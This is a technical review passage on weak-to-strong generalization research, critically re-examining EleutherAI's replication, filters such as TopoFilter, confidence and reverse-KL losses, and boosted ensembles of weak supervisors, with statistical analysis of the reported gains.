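Discarding 10% of the training examples could not have helped much, even with an excellent probe. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 25% of the examples. If all the discarded examples are errors, 15 errors remain among the 90 examples kept from every 100, an error rate of about 17%. If the probe does no better than chance, the rate stays at 25%. The actual rate would be somewhere in between.

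### TopoFilter

EleutherAI also tried TopoFilter, a more elaborate two-step filter from research on image classification. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise*. It builds on the observation that correctly labelled examples of a class tend to cluster together in a good network's activations, while wrongly labelled ones are scattered among other classes.

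1. Link each example to its nearest neighbors. For each class, keep only the examples with that label and the links between them, then find the largest connected group and discard everything outside it. Wu and colleagues call this step TopoCC.
2. Look at the nearest neighbors of each remaining example. Discard the example if fewer than a set fraction ζ of them share its label. This strips away the outer edge of each group, where errors are more common.

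EleutherAI used 50 neighbors in both steps and adjusted ζ so that the filter would remove 10% of the data in total. This was impossible on seven datasets because TopoCC alone had removed more than 10%. TopoFilter did no better than the other filters.

One possible reason is that the theory behind TopoFilter assumes a different kind of error. Wu and colleagues prove that the method finds mostly clean data if every example in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled, but a weak supervisor's errors depend on an example's content. It may misjudge a whole family of similar questions, which will then sit close together with the same wrong label and look just like a clean cluster. TopoFilter is therefore designed for randomly flipped labels, which Burns and colleagues showed students can already overcome without help.

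EleutherAI's procedure also differs from the original method, in which the network trains on the selected examples and the filter then makes a new selection from the network's new activations, so the two improve together. EleutherAI describes a filter that uses the fixed activations of the pretrained model, so training does not affect the selection.

### Sixteen wins out of 21

The confidence loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI ran two significance tests, and neither reached the usual 5% level. A third test, which uses only the count of 16 out of 21, does reach it.

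| Test | What it takes into account | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | the size of each difference | 0.135 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | the direction of each difference and its rank by size | 0.079 |
| Sign test | the direction only | 0.013 |

The sign test asks how often a fair coin would come up heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses:

$$p = \frac{1}{2^{21}}\sum_{k=16}^{21}\binom{21}{k} = \frac{27{,}896}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 0.013$$

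The three tests disagree because the confidence loss won on most datasets but tended to lose by larger margins than it won. The Wilcoxon test ranks the 21 differences by size, from smallest (1) to largest (21), ignoring direction, then adds up the ranks of the wins and of the losses separately. If there were no ties, its p-value of 0.079 means that the 16 wins account for about 156 of the total of 231, and the five losses for about 75. The average rank was therefore just below 10 for a win and about 15 for a loss.

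In a made-up example where the 16 wins and the five losses were all by 0.01, the t-test would give a p-value of about 0.006. If the losses were by 0.02 instead, the t-test would give about 0.16. The sign test would give 0.013 in both cases.

The sign test checks whether the loss helps on more than half of datasets like these, while the t-test checks whether it helps on average. Both matter to someone who wants to use the method on a new task, because a method that usually helps a little but sometimes hurts a lot may not be worth using. EleutherAI treats the Wilcoxon test as a test of the median, which is correct only if the differences are distributed symmetrically. A pattern of many small wins and a few large losses suggests they are not, so the sign test is a better test of the median.

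Some of the large losses could come from datasets with a narrow gap between supervisor and ceiling, which inflates any difference in PGR without changing its direction. EleutherAI compares the two loss functions by PGR, but the post does not specify whether the significance tests also used it. If they did, one or two such datasets could have dominated the t-test without affecting the sign test.

The sign test is not conclusive, because it treats the 21 datasets as independent trials and they are not. Two are versions of SciQ, three are about the sentiment of short texts, and several test everyday commonsense reasoning. If both SciQ versions were wins and counted as one, the result would be 15 wins out of 20, with a p-value of 0.021. If the 21 datasets were only as informative as ten independent ones with eight wins, the p-value would be 0.055.

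The sign test was also added after the results were known. Anyone who knew that the count was 16 out of 21 and that two other tests had failed could predict that this one would succeed. The confidence loss was also one of several methods in the study, and the best of several useless methods will often look good by chance. This is a milder concern here because EleutherAI took the method from the original paper and did not pick it out afterwards. All three p-values are one-sided, so only a benefit counts as evidence. Burns and colleagues had found that the loss made smaller students slightly worse, so an effect in either direction was possible. Two-sided p-values would be twice as large.

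The t-test also does not show that the loss has no effect. Its p-value implies that the average gain was about a quarter of the standard deviation across datasets. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop nearly as large as that average gain to a gain almost three times as large. If the true effect were as big as the observed one, a study would need about 100 independent datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting it with this test.

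More seeds might reduce that number. EleutherAI does not state how many seeds it ran. If it ran only one per dataset, each of the 21 differences includes random variation from two training runs. In the follow-up by Mallen and Belrose, accuracy averaged over several datasets typically had a standard deviation of one to three percentage points across three seeds, though mostly with much less training data. Variation of that size could easily hide a small effect of the loss. In later tests, Mallen and Belrose found the loss "not particularly effective" with the same two models, while *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a modest gain with GPT-2 models.

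### Two explanations for the negative results

EleutherAI's methods did not improve on ordinary weak-to-strong training. One of the two possible explanations it offers is that ordinary training already brings out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, which would leave little for other methods to add.

A PGR below 1 means the same model does better when trained on correct labels, but the size of that gap does not show how much hidden knowledge is left. The ceiling model can also learn new things from the correct labels, and no method that uses only weak labels could be expected to recover that new knowledge.

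Better evidence comes from Mallen and Belrose, who improved the same student by putting two example questions with weak labels in front of every prompt, which makes the task clearer to the model. With about 650 weak labels and no ground-truth labels, this raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, averaged over three datasets. Ordinary training on that many labels had therefore not brought out everything the student could do. The advantage might shrink with many more weak labels, because the training itself would make the task clear, so this result counts against the explanation only when data is scarce.

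The other explanation is that the models were too small. Burns and colleagues saw the large benefit of the confidence loss only with a very wide gap between supervisor and student. To find its own place on their chart, EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that developers increase training data in proportion to model size, so that compute grows with the square of the number of parameters:

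$$\left(\frac{8}{2000}\right)^2 = 1.6\times10^{-5}, \qquad \left(\frac{0.5}{2000}\right)^2 \approx 6\times10^{-8}$$

By this estimate, the student, Llama 3 8B, used about one 60,000th of GPT-4's compute. The supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, used about one 16-millionth, which is close to the smallest supervisor in the original study. The student therefore used 256 times as much compute as the supervisor, compared with about ten million times for the pair that recovered nearly 80% of the gap. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as the student, the ratio would be about 20,000.

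These positions are rough because GPT-4's size is a guess and developers often train small models on more data than the proportional rule implies. Still, the gap is so much narrower than the original one that the study provides little evidence against the claim about very wide gaps. At the scale it tested, which most outside researchers can afford, the method helped slightly at best.

If ordinary training already brings out what the model knows, the added methods should keep failing with larger students, but if the models were too small, at least the confidence loss should begin to work. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing more than one pair of models.

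Because the results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI concludes that people supervising a system more capable than themselves would not know in advance whether a given method helps or hurts on their task. To find out, they would need at least some labels more reliable than their own unaided judgment for a validation set. Training on weak labels is therefore not a complete solution to supervising such systems, even if it usually works.

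### The w2s library

EleutherAI released its code as a library called w2s. A single command runs the default experiment on a chosen dataset. Users can also select a different loss, set the number of strong-to-strong rounds, or add a probe that relabels or filters the data. Low-rank finetuning is on by default, and the documentation describes the alternative as somewhat untested.

The default loss in EleutherAI's code includes the confidence term, so anyone who wants to run naive finetuning has to select plain cross-entropy explicitly. OpenAI's code uses plain cross-entropy by default, so results from the two repositories' basic commands are not directly comparable.

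The library stores the supervisor's predictions, the supervisor's and ceiling's scores, and the activations in a shared folder and reuses them in later experiments. Testing a new loss then requires training only one new student per dataset, which saves a lot of computing. Comparisons between methods are also fairer because every student learns from identical labels. However, an error in the shared supervisor or ceiling shifts every PGR. Users also have to name a new folder when they change either model, or the program may combine new students with an old supervisor's results.

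*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) reused the two models and 19 of the datasets from EleutherAI's test to study which training examples produce weak-to-strong generalization. The hypothesis is that the useful examples contain both an easy pattern, which lets the weak model label them correctly, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can detect. The strong model could learn the hard pattern from these "overlap" examples and apply it where the easy one is missing. The researchers estimated which examples were overlap examples and varied their share of the training data from 0 to 100%.

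Student accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap examples, but on some datasets the student came close to its ceiling, while on others it barely improved on its supervisor. It could do worse than its supervisor where overlap examples were few or hard to identify. These worse results do not contradict EleutherAI's 21 positive results, because the students here trained on specially selected data, and when overlap examples are rare, a training set with a high share of them has to be small.

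*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* also used linear probes in place of finetuned students. Its probes often beat their supervisors, whereas EleutherAI's did badly on many datasets. This is probably because EleutherAI appears to have measured its probes against a finetuned supervisor and a finetuned ceiling, which are harder to match than other probes. The probe-based PGRs from the two studies therefore cannot be compared directly, even though both studies used Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B on largely the same data.

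## Confidence losses re-tested in later papers

In EleutherAI's test, the auxiliary confidence loss beat cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the test used a single pair of models, and it was unclear whether the gain was real. Researchers who propose a new loss for weak-to-strong training usually run the 2023 losses as baselines, which repeats part of the original work with other models and data. In these re-tests, the confidence loss does better than naive finetuning somewhat more often than it does worse. Most of the differences are under one point of accuracy, and in one case the student trained with the confidence loss scored almost three points below its supervisor.

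Three papers supply most of this evidence. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* compares the usual training loss with versions that swap the roles of student and supervisor. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, compare five losses, including two that mix the usual and swapped versions. Lang and colleagues compare their own selective method with six losses. Wei Yao, Ziqiao Wang and Yong Liu worked on both of the first two papers, so only the work by Lang and colleagues is independent of the other two.

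### What the rival losses change

The student can only beat its supervisor by disagreeing with it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, express this as a bound:

$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \ge \text{error}_{\text{supervisor}} - C\sqrt{D(\text{supervisor},\ \text{student})}$$

D is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and C is a constant. The errors are KL divergences from the truth. If the student fits the weak labels perfectly, D is zero and so is the gain. All the losses in this section are designed to keep the student from too readily matching weak labels that differ from its own predictions.

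Write p for the student's probability of "yes" and q for the supervisor's.

- Reverse KL is p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)). Naive finetuning is equivalent to minimizing the forward version, which has p and q the other way round.
- Reverse cross-entropy is −p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q). It equals reverse KL plus the student's entropy, so it also rewards confident predictions.
- Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence takes the midpoint between p and q and averages the KL divergences of the two predictions from it. It can never exceed ln 2, which limits the damage from any one bad label.
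- The adaptive confidence loss replaces the fixed weight α in the original confidence loss with a weight calculated for each example.
- Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy (CACE) uses reverse cross-entropy on the examples where the supervisor is least sure and ordinary cross-entropy on the rest. Symmetric cross-entropy adds the two together on every example.

*Revisiting* motivates reverse KL by its "mode-seeking" behavior. When a simple curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimizing forward KL spreads the curve over both peaks, while minimizing reverse KL concentrates it on one. This does not carry over directly to yes-or-no questions, because the student's probability p can match any probability q the supervisor gives, and both losses are lowest when p equals q. The losses differ in their gradients with respect to the student's log-odds, which are p − q for naive finetuning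 and p(1−p)[ln(p/(1−p)) − ln(q/(1−q))] for reverse KL.

The table shows the push toward "no" when the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans toward "yes". A negative number is a push toward "yes".

| Loss | Student at 0.55 | Student at 0.80 | Student at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Reverse KL | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
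| Reverse cross-entropy | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| JS divergence | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The numbers are best compared within each row, since the losses differ in overall scale, which common optimizers largely cancel out. Naive finetuning produces the largest gradient when the student is most confident that its supervisor is wrong. The reverse losses produce little gradient when the student is very confident, so they preserve its disagreements without an added confidence term. The original confidence loss preserves them by shifting the training target toward the student's own predictions.

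The adaptive loss has a stranger effect. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, designed it for image models, so that the student would rely on its own answer when it had good reason to. They define the weight on the student's own answer as

$$\beta(x) = \frac{e^{\text{CE}(f(x),\,\hat f(x))}}{e^{\text{CE}(f(x),\,\hat f(x))} + e^{\text{CE}(f(x),\,\hat f_w(x))}}$$

where the hats mark each model's preferred answer. If the two models prefer the same answer, β is 0.5. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the formula reduces to one minus the student's confidence. A student that is 80% sure gets a weight of 0.2 on its own answer, and one that is 95% sure gets 0.05. As printed, the formula trusts the student less the surer it is, which is the opposite of the stated aim. The sign may be different in the code.

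### The re-tests

*Revisiting* used GPT-2 models in four sizes, giving six pairs of a smaller supervisor and a larger student. The main tasks were CAI-Harmless, where the model has to pick the less harmful of two replies, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on which replies people preferred. Each stage had 4,000 examples. The researchers tried the confidence loss only on CAI-Harmless, with α at 0.2, and it did slightly better than plain cross-entropy. Using reverse cross-entropy for the weak-label part of the loss raised scores further.

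This is a little surprising, because OpenAI had said that the confidence loss did not work on preference data. But a weight of 0.2 is small. In the example from the original experiment, where the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, the training target is 0.44. With the original weights it would be 0.65 or 0.825.

Xu and colleagues kept the same two datasets, sample sizes and training settings and added three pairs of Qwen models, with up to 14 billion parameters. Their scores for the confidence loss are mixed. They also prove an upper bound on the student's error that includes the entropy of its predictions, so a more confident student has a tighter bound. This is a reason to expect the confidence loss to help, but a tighter bound does not guarantee a lower error.

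Lang and colleagues tested the other losses in the same setup as their naive runs with OpenAI's code. Their own selective method first trains the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. The student then trains on its own label if the predicted probability is above 0.8, and otherwise on a weak label averaged with the labels of similar questions.

The table gives test accuracies in percent, with the difference from naive finetuning in brackets. Each paper's own method is the selective method for Lang and colleagues and CACE for Xu and colleagues.

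| Paper | Supervisor, student | Dataset | Naive | Confidence loss | Own method | Seeds | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | SciQ | 77.90 | 82.20 (+4.30) | 83.30 | not stated | none |
| | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | BoolQ | 65.89 | 62.22 (−3.67) | 68.64 | | |
| | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | CosmosQA | 71.99 | 73.37 (+1.38) | 75.11 | | |
| | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | SciQ | 88.10 | 89.50 (+1.40) | 90.60 | | |
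| | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | BoolQ | 80.85 | 82.53 (+1.68) | 83.39 | | |
| | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | CosmosQA | 81.37 | 81.34 (−0.03) | 83.85 | | |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2, GPT-2-medium | CAI-Harmless | 93.05 | 92.81 (−0.24) | 93.44 | at least 3 | none |
| | GPT-2, GPT-2-large | CAI-Harmless | 93.88 | 94.51 (+0.63) | 94.78 | | |
| | GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large | CAI-Harmless | 95.47 | 95.40 (−0.07) | 95.62 | | |
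| | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-7B | CAI-Harmless | 96.45 | 96.40 (−0.05) | 96.75 | | |
| | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | CAI-Harmless | 96.03 | 95.65 (−0.38) | 96.08 | | |
| | Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B | CAI-Harmless | 96.48 | 96.13 (−0.35) | 96.58 | | |
| | GPT-2, GPT-2-medium | HH-RLHF | 66.15 | 66.21 (+0.06) | 66.18 | | |
| | GPT-2, GPT-2-large | HH-RLHF | 67.69 | 67.73 (+0.04) | 67.82 | | |
| | GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large | HH-RLHF | 67.93 | 68.08 (+0.15) | 68.11 | | |
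| | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-7B | HH-RLHF | 68.45 | 68.80 (+0.35) | 69.20 | | |
| | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | HH-RLHF | 66.03 | 67.73 (+1.70) | 69.20 | | |
| | Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B | HH-RLHF | 67.90 | 69.20 (+1.30) | 69.78 | | |
| *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* | six GPT-2 pairs | CAI-Harmless | chart only | slightly higher | higher still | 3 | error bars |

### How often the confidence loss wins

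The confidence loss beats naive finetuning in 11 of the 18 comparisons with reported numbers, including four of six from Lang and colleagues and seven of 12 from Xu and colleagues. If each comparison were a coin flip, 11 or more wins would occur about 24% of the time. The average gain is 0.8 points for Lang and colleagues and 0.3 for Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues also tested three Qwen pairs on Amazon product reviews, where the confidence loss gained 0.3 to 0.6 points each time. They tested two image models on ImageNet, where it gained 1.4 points with one and made no difference with the other.

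Neither paper reports a spread, so noise can only be estimated roughly, from test-item error. The standard error of a difference is about 0.7 points on HH-RLHF and 0.35 on CAI-Harmless, given Xu and colleagues' 4,000 test examples and the typical correlation of 0.5 between models. Only one of the 12 differences, the gain of 1.70, exceeds two standard errors. The other 11 could easily be noise, although a higher correlation would make some of them more convincing.

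Lang and colleagues report larger differences, but these probably come from single runs. Every SciQ accuracy in their main comparison is a multiple of 0.1%, as it would be for one model tested on 1,000 questions, whereas an average over several seeds usually would not be. The 4.3-point gain with GPT-2 as the supervisor is still more than three times the standard error due to the choice of test questions.

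On BoolQ, the confidence loss lowered the student's score by 3.67 points. The naive student had narrowly beaten its supervisor, but the confidence-loss student scored 2.7 points below it. The adaptive loss and the product loss from OpenAI's code also left the student below its supervisor. So a method that increases weak-to-strong generalization on one dataset can remove it on another, even with the same two models.

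The confidence loss helped less on average when the gap between models was larger, whereas Burns and colleagues found that its benefit grows with the gap. Qwen-14B has more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 and about eight times as many as Qwen-1.8B. The loss raised PGR by an average of 2 percentage points across the three datasets with GPT-2 as the supervisor, and by 10 points with Qwen-1.8B. This is weak evidence against the original finding, because the BoolQ result accounts for most of the difference and even the wider gap is much narrower than the one in the original experiment.

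### The problem of under-tuned baselines

Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's, and they know it better, so they notice when it isn't working properly. A baseline may therefore lose because little effort went into tuning it. This problem is worse for the confidence loss than for naive finetuning, because the confidence loss has a weight, a warm-up schedule and a threshold that can all be set badly.

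The threshold causes problems in small batches. Xu and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", as in the original, but they trained on batches of 16 for the preference tasks. Even if the classes are balanced overall, a random batch of 16 contains eight of each only about 20% of the time. In the other batches, the threshold puts at least one example on the wrong side. *Revisiting* cites instability in small batches as its reason for choosing a weight of 0.2.

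Xu and colleagues also appear to describe the warm-up backwards, which is a more serious concern. In the original method, the weight on the student's own predictions starts at zero, because an untrained student's predictions aren't yet worth reinforcing. Xu and colleagues put a weight of β on the weak labels and 1 − β on the student's predictions, then raise β from zero, so, taken literally, their students start by learning from their own untrained predictions. This could be a notation error, but if the code follows the text, their baseline nearly reverses the original method. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the JS loss to this field, describes the warm-up in the same way.

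Choosing the best of many settings has the opposite effect, because it inflates a method's results. For each model pair, Xu and colleagues report the best result from six settings of the confidence loss, five of symmetric cross-entropy and four of CACE, but naive finetuning had only one setting. They describe no validation set, so they appear to have chosen the best settings by test accuracy. This requires correct labels, which weak-to-strong training is supposed to do without.

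If six settings are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the best score will on average be 1.27σ above the true value. If σ is only 0.2 points, this advantage is 0.25 points, which equals the confidence loss's entire average gain in Xu and colleagues' table.

CACE beat naive finetuning in all 12 comparisons, by 0.67 points on average. Picking the best of four settings would produce a gain that large by chance only if the noise in scores had a standard deviation of about 0.65 points. But almost two thirds of the total gain comes from the two pairs with Qwen-14B as the student on HH-RLHF. Naive finetuning did unusually badly in both, with Qwen-14B scoring lower than the smaller Qwen-7B did when supervised by Qwen-1.8B. All the Qwen models used the same learning rate, so a better rate for Qwen-14B might have removed much of the gain.

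Lang and colleagues' selective method has a different kind of advantage because part of it trains on correct labels. That part predicts whether the student knows an answer, and it trains on ARC, a set of science exam questions. Lang and colleagues also trained a student on this extra task without using it to select labels. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, the extra task alone raised accuracy over naive finetuning by 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA. The full method gained about 2.5 points on each, so much of its lead over the baselines could come from the additional data. When they replaced ARC with either of two other datasets, the method fell slightly below the JS loss on BoolQ.

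Tuning can make these comparisons fairer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) re-ran both the confidence and adaptive losses, tuning the learning rate and training length in each experiment. Wen and colleagues used hand-tuned baselines.

In these papers, the confidence loss and naive finetuning are both baselines, so comparing them with each other is less prone to bias than comparing either with the new method. The gain on SciQ is credible because Lang and colleagues had nothing to gain from it and used default settings. The basic effect is also credible, since light tuning would tend to hide it.

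The failures show that the confidence loss is unreliable with default settings on a new task, but a carefully tuned version might still work. The least trustworthy results are the rankings in which a paper's own method comes first, because much of its lead could come from extra tuning, selection on the test set or extra labels.

### Whether a winning loss wins again

The best protection against this bias is for other researchers to re-run the new method later as a baseline. The adaptive confidence loss did badly when others re-ran it. Guo and colleagues had found that it beat the original confidence loss on almost every image task they tried. In most of their comparisons, the student also had the correct labels, which makes the task quite different from weak-to-strong training. In the seven comparisons that used only weak labels, the adaptive loss always did better, but by only 0.1 to 0.4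 points.

When Lang and colleagues tested the adaptive loss on language tasks, it beat naive finetuning in only two of six settings and lowered the student's score by 1.7 points on average. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, it was three to four points worse on all three datasets. The inverted weight may be part of the reason, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a weight between 0 and 0.5 should give a result between those of naive finetuning and the confidence loss, and on SciQ the adaptive loss was worse than both. The change from many image classes to two possible answers, or a difference in implementation, could also have mattered.

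The JS loss did better as a baseline in a later paper than in the f-divergence paper that proposed it. In the original paper, Yao and colleagues found it marginally worse than cross-entropy with ordinary weak labels. Its main success came after they inverted half of the weak labels at random. But such labels carry almost no information, and every loss then scored below 50% on CAI-Harmless, so the ranking there is little evidence of which one learns better. Lang and colleagues re-tested JS with ordinary weak labels. It beat naive finetuning by up to 2.5 points in four of six settings and trailed it by less than 0.1 points in the other two.

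Reverse cross-entropy replicated less consistently. With GPT-2 models, *Revisiting* found that it matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12 settings. Xu and colleagues found that it did better on all six HH-RLHF pairs but worse on five of six CAI-Harmless pairs, including all three with Qwen models. On ImageNet it was 12 to 17 points worse. A likely reason is that its gradient for each class shrinks with the student's probability for that class, and an untrained student spreads its probability over 1,000 classes, so the gradients start out very small. CACE avoided this drop because it uses reverse cross-entropy on only part of the data.

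Reverse KL has the best record. In *Revisiting*, it beat forward KL in all 12 GPT-2 settings. The advantage nearly disappeared with Pythia, another family of small open models, where the reverse losses won in only 7 of 12 settings. *Revisiting* suggests that Pythia supervisors make fewer of the errors that reverse losses guard against. It also proves that a student trained with reverse KL will beat its supervisor by at least the amount of their disagreement, if only the student's last layer is trained and that layer can represent the truth. In practice, students trained with the reverse losses matched or beat their supervisors in 10 of 12 settings for each model family, so those conditions do not always hold.

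Lang and colleagues found that reverse KL beat naive finetuning in all six of their settings, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. If each method were equally likely to win in each setting, reverse KL would win all six less than 2% of the time. However, all the alternative losses are compared with the same naive run in each setting, so an unlucky naive run would make them all look good. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, all five alternative losses beat naive finetuning on both SciQ and BoolQ. On SciQ, reverse KL scored 88.6%, exactly what *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports for naive finetuning with the same two models.

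## Combining several weak supervisors

The losses in the previous section change how a student learns from imperfect labels. Other researchers have tried to improve the labels by letting several weak supervisors vote as an ensemble. Three studies report some gains for students, mostly of one to three points of accuracy. Only some of the gains are larger than the noise, and two of the studies contradict each other on the same dataset and model family.

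### Why a vote can help

If three supervisors each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. With five supervisors it is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than any one of them.

Real models make partly correlated errors. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* compared five small models from different developers on SciQ, where they averaged 71% accuracy. Two models typically gave the same answer about 75% of the time, so both were wrong on about 16% of questions, compared with 8% if their errors had been independent. These shared errors remove much of the benefit of voting, although the paper describes this level of agreement as low.

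Bagging and boosting are two standard ways to get different models out of one dataset. Bagging trains each model on its own random sample of the data. Boosting trains the models one after another, focusing each on the errors of the previous one.

### How EnsemW2S adapts AdaBoost

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, gives every training example a weight, raises the weights of the examples the latest model got wrong, and gives more accurate models a bigger vote. Every model must have a weighted error below 50%, because a model with a higher error would get a negative vote.

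A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so even a useful model may miss more than half of them. The usual fix for many classes adds ln(c − 1) to each vote, where c is the number of classes. With 50,000 tokens, this adds 10.8 to every vote and makes them all nearly equal. *EnsemW2S* instead uses the error rate of the model before any finetuning, ε_pre:

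$$\alpha_t = \ln\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t} + \ln\frac{\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}{1-\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}$$

Here ε_t is the weighted error of model t and α_t is its vote, which is positive whenever the model does better than it did before finetuning. The procedure treats each token of an answer as a separate example:

1. Draw tokens at random according to their weights, and train a new model on those tokens within their original answers.
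2. Calculate its weighted error and its vote. Stop if the error is no lower than ε_pre.
3. Multiply the weight of every token it got wrong by e^α, rescale all the weights and repeat, for at most five models.
4. To label new questions, add up the models' token probabilities, each multiplied by that model's vote.

Suppose ε_pre is 0.8 and the new model's error is 0.4. The model's vote has weight ln 1.5 + ln 4 ≈ 1.79, so each missed token's weight is multiplied by 6. Missed tokens then carry 80% of the total weight, up from 40%. In general, their new share equals ε_pre, whereas in ordinary AdaBoost it is half.

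The paper lists votes mostly between 9 and 11 for Pythia models, so the new formula does not seem to have made them much less equal. A vote of 10 would multiply the weight of a missed token by about 22,000. If the code works as described, later models train almost entirely on their predecessors' mistakes.

### Results by model family

In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers used ordinary AdaBoost with OpenAI's released code on yes-or-no questions from SciQ. Accuracy improved by an average of 6.5% when they split the data at random, and by 3% when the supervisors learned from easy questions and labelled hard ones. On the easy-hard split, boosting made the smallest GPT-2 a better supervisor, but students the size of GPT-2-XL or larger did not improve. Jeon and colleagues designed a different ensemble for data shifts like this one from easy to hard questions.

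The ensemble raised student accuracy on all three randomly split datasets when Qwen2.5-3B supervised Qwen2.5-7B.

| Dataset | Supervisor, single → ensemble | Student, single → ensemble | Student with no weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.0 → 57.0 | 56.7 → 58.7 | 56.0 |
| QuaRTz | 81.3 → 85.2 | 85.0 → 88.1 | 83.5 |
| Math-mc | 61.7 → 64.0 | 62.9 → 65.0 | 62.9 |

These students also trained on the correct labels used to train their supervisors, which makes the task easier than standard weak-to-strong training. The last column shows the 7B model's score when trained on those correct labels alone. Adding a single supervisor's labels raised that score by at most 1.5 points, while adding the ensemble's labels raised it by two to five.

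The paper gives no spread for the Qwen results, and most of the QuaRTz scores match whole numbers of correct answers, as scores from single runs would. The 3.1-point student gain on QuaRTz is about two and a half standard errors, assuming the typical correlation of 0.5 between models. The easy-hard split results are harder to use because they appear to contain errors. For example, the student's gain on Math-mc is 3.9 points in the table but 1.2 in the text.

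The researchers also tried giving five Qwen models equal votes. The equal vote did about as well as a single model in most cases, but on QuaRTz the 3B ensemble scored 76.0%, five points below a single model. The comparison somewhat favors the weighted vote, because the researchers used validation data to choose how many models it included.

The Pythia models range from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and form 15 pairs, each with a smaller supervisor and a larger student. According to the *EnsemW2S* project page, boosting improves small supervisors more than large ones, possibly because large models learn all they can in the first round and have nothing different to learn in the next.

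### Reading a small gain on QuaRTz

One of the Pythia tables reports a single run of each supervisor-student pair on QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another. With Pythia-70M as the supervisor and Pythia-160M as the student, the ensemble raised accuracy from 0.5077 to 0.5255. The table lists this gain of 1.8 percentage points as a 3.5% improvement, which is relative to the original accuracy.

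The *QuaRTz* test set has 784 two-option questions (Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), so the two students' scores correspond to 398 and 412 correct answers. This difference of 14 questions is about one standard error if their results have a correlation of 0.5, and less if they are independent. Random guessing would get 392 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 14, and would get 412 or more right about 8% of the time.

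Three students, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, all score 0.5255. This could happen if they always chose the same option and that option was correct 52.55% of the time. Tafjord and colleagues do not report how often each option is correct, but their dataset's design makes this explanation unlikely, because half of the questions are flipped versions of the other half. For example, one question asks whether more rain makes land wetter or drier, and its partner asks about less rain. A student that always preferred "wetter" would get exactly one of the two right. If all the pairs are intact and have the same options, such a student would score 0.5000 on the whole test.

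The repeated score may be a coincidence, or the three students may have learned similar behavior from their Pythia-70M supervisors. Either way, it should not count as three separate confirmations.

The paper also repeats the experiment three times and reports averages with standard errors. The gains for the same three students are 0.6 ± 0.5, 1.7 ± 0.4 and 0.9 ± 0.3 points, compared with 1.8, 1.8 and 2.0 in the single runs. PGR is not informative here because the 160M ceiling is only 0.6 points above its supervisor.

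With three runs on each side, a gain needs to be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. This is how the repeated runs come out on that standard:

| Dataset and split | Students that improved | Average gain, points | Gains above 2.8 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz, random | 15 of 15 | 1.4 | 4 |
| QuaRTz, easy-hard | 13 of 15 | 0.8 | 3 |
| ARC, random | 14 of 15 | 0.4 | 3 |
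| ARC, easy-hard | 14 of 15 | 0.5 | 7 |

Fifty-six of the 60 students improved, and 17 of the gains exceeded the threshold, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The comparisons are not independent because they share supervisors and test questions, but seed noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Most of the 17 gains are hard to interpret. The three on the easy-hard split of QuaRTz only lifted students to about 50%, the level of guessing. All the students on the easy-hard split of ARC scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers picked the hard questions using the errors of a Pythia-160M model, so a student could gain there just by becoming less like that model. The clearest success is Pythia-1B supervising Pythia-1.4B on the random split of QuaRTz, where the student rose from 58.9% to 61.7%. In the three gains on the random split of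 ARC, the students also scored above the level of guessing, but none of the gains is much more than one point.

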